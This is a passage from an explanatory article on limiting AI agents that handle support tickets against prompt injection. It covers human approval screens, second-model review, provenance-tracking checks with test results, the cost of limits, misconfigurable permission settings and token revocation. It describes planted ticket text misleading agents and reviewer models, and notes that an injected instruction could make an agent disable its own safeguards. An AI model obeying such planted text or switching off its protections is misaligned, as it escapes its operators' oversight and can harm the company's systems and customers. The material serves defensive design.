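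Approval is therefore worth most when it is rare and concerns a single consequential action. From these studies and the IBM test, a useful screen for the ticket review would show:

- The company's original instruction and limits, word for word.
- The exact action, its arguments and its destination, taken from the harness's own record and not from the agent's description.
- The raw text of the ticket that led to the request, including hidden text, and who wrote it.
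- The combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, and whether anyone can undo it.
- The evidence for each of these statements, with any gaps shown as gaps.

The software must then carry out exactly what the person approved, and ask again if any argument changes.

A screen that shows what an action would do helps less against a false explanation of why the action is needed. An engineer can understand exactly what restoring an older database version would do and still believe the ticket's false diagnosis. The screen should therefore also show the result of an independent test of that diagnosis.

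Human approval is also difficult at night, when a request has to wait until morning or someone has to be woken. A second model can review requests at any hour, but planted text can mislead it too, and OpenAI advises against relying on such a check alone for actions that must never happen automatically.

Fixed software checks can do some of this work. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used software that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked any action that broke the user's limits or that it couldn't assess. With an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120. They suggest sending the cases the software can't decide to people and telling them what evidence is missing.

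### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback is lost automation. The original ticket reviewer could have fixed a simple fault overnight, but the redesigned one leaves a report for an engineer. Koutidis and colleagues accept that their short list suits containing an attack better than repairing a system. Installing a patch or undoing a configuration change would need a longer list or a person's approval. The loss is greater when records are incomplete. Hossain and colleagues found that their software check let only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finish when it had access to only part of the agent's activity.

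OpenAI warns that limits that get in the way too often push staff towards tools that nobody supervises. It recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what would justify an exception.

Fine-grained policies are also hard to write. OpenClaw has permission lists for the whole system, for each agent, for each session and for each tool, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. Eykholt and colleagues found that this makes mistakes likely. An automatic audit may miss these mistakes, because a policy can be valid without doing what the user intended.

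A single setting can remove an agent's safeguards. ServiceNow has an option, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them is set to. In GitHub's workflows, the author can configure the approved outputs to merge pull requests automatically, which removes human review unless another rule requires it. Sandboxes are often optional. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw's is, and quotes documentation that describes it as "not a perfect security boundary". OpenClaw usually runs with its user's rights, so an injected instruction might also make it switch off protections in its own settings. The policy that limits an agent therefore has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

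An update can also give a write function to a connector that could previously only read, so the company should keep new functions switched off until someone has reviewed them. It also needs a way to withdraw access quickly. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent doesn't cancel the access tokens it has already received, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. A token the company fails to cancel is less dangerous if it expires within minutes, which Cline's did not.

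The company can test these limits without writing any injections. An engineer replaces the model with a script that requests the most harmful actions it can, such as reading the customer table, contacting an outside address or asking a stronger agent for help. If an action succeeds, an attacker could achieve it too with a planted ticket that fools the model.
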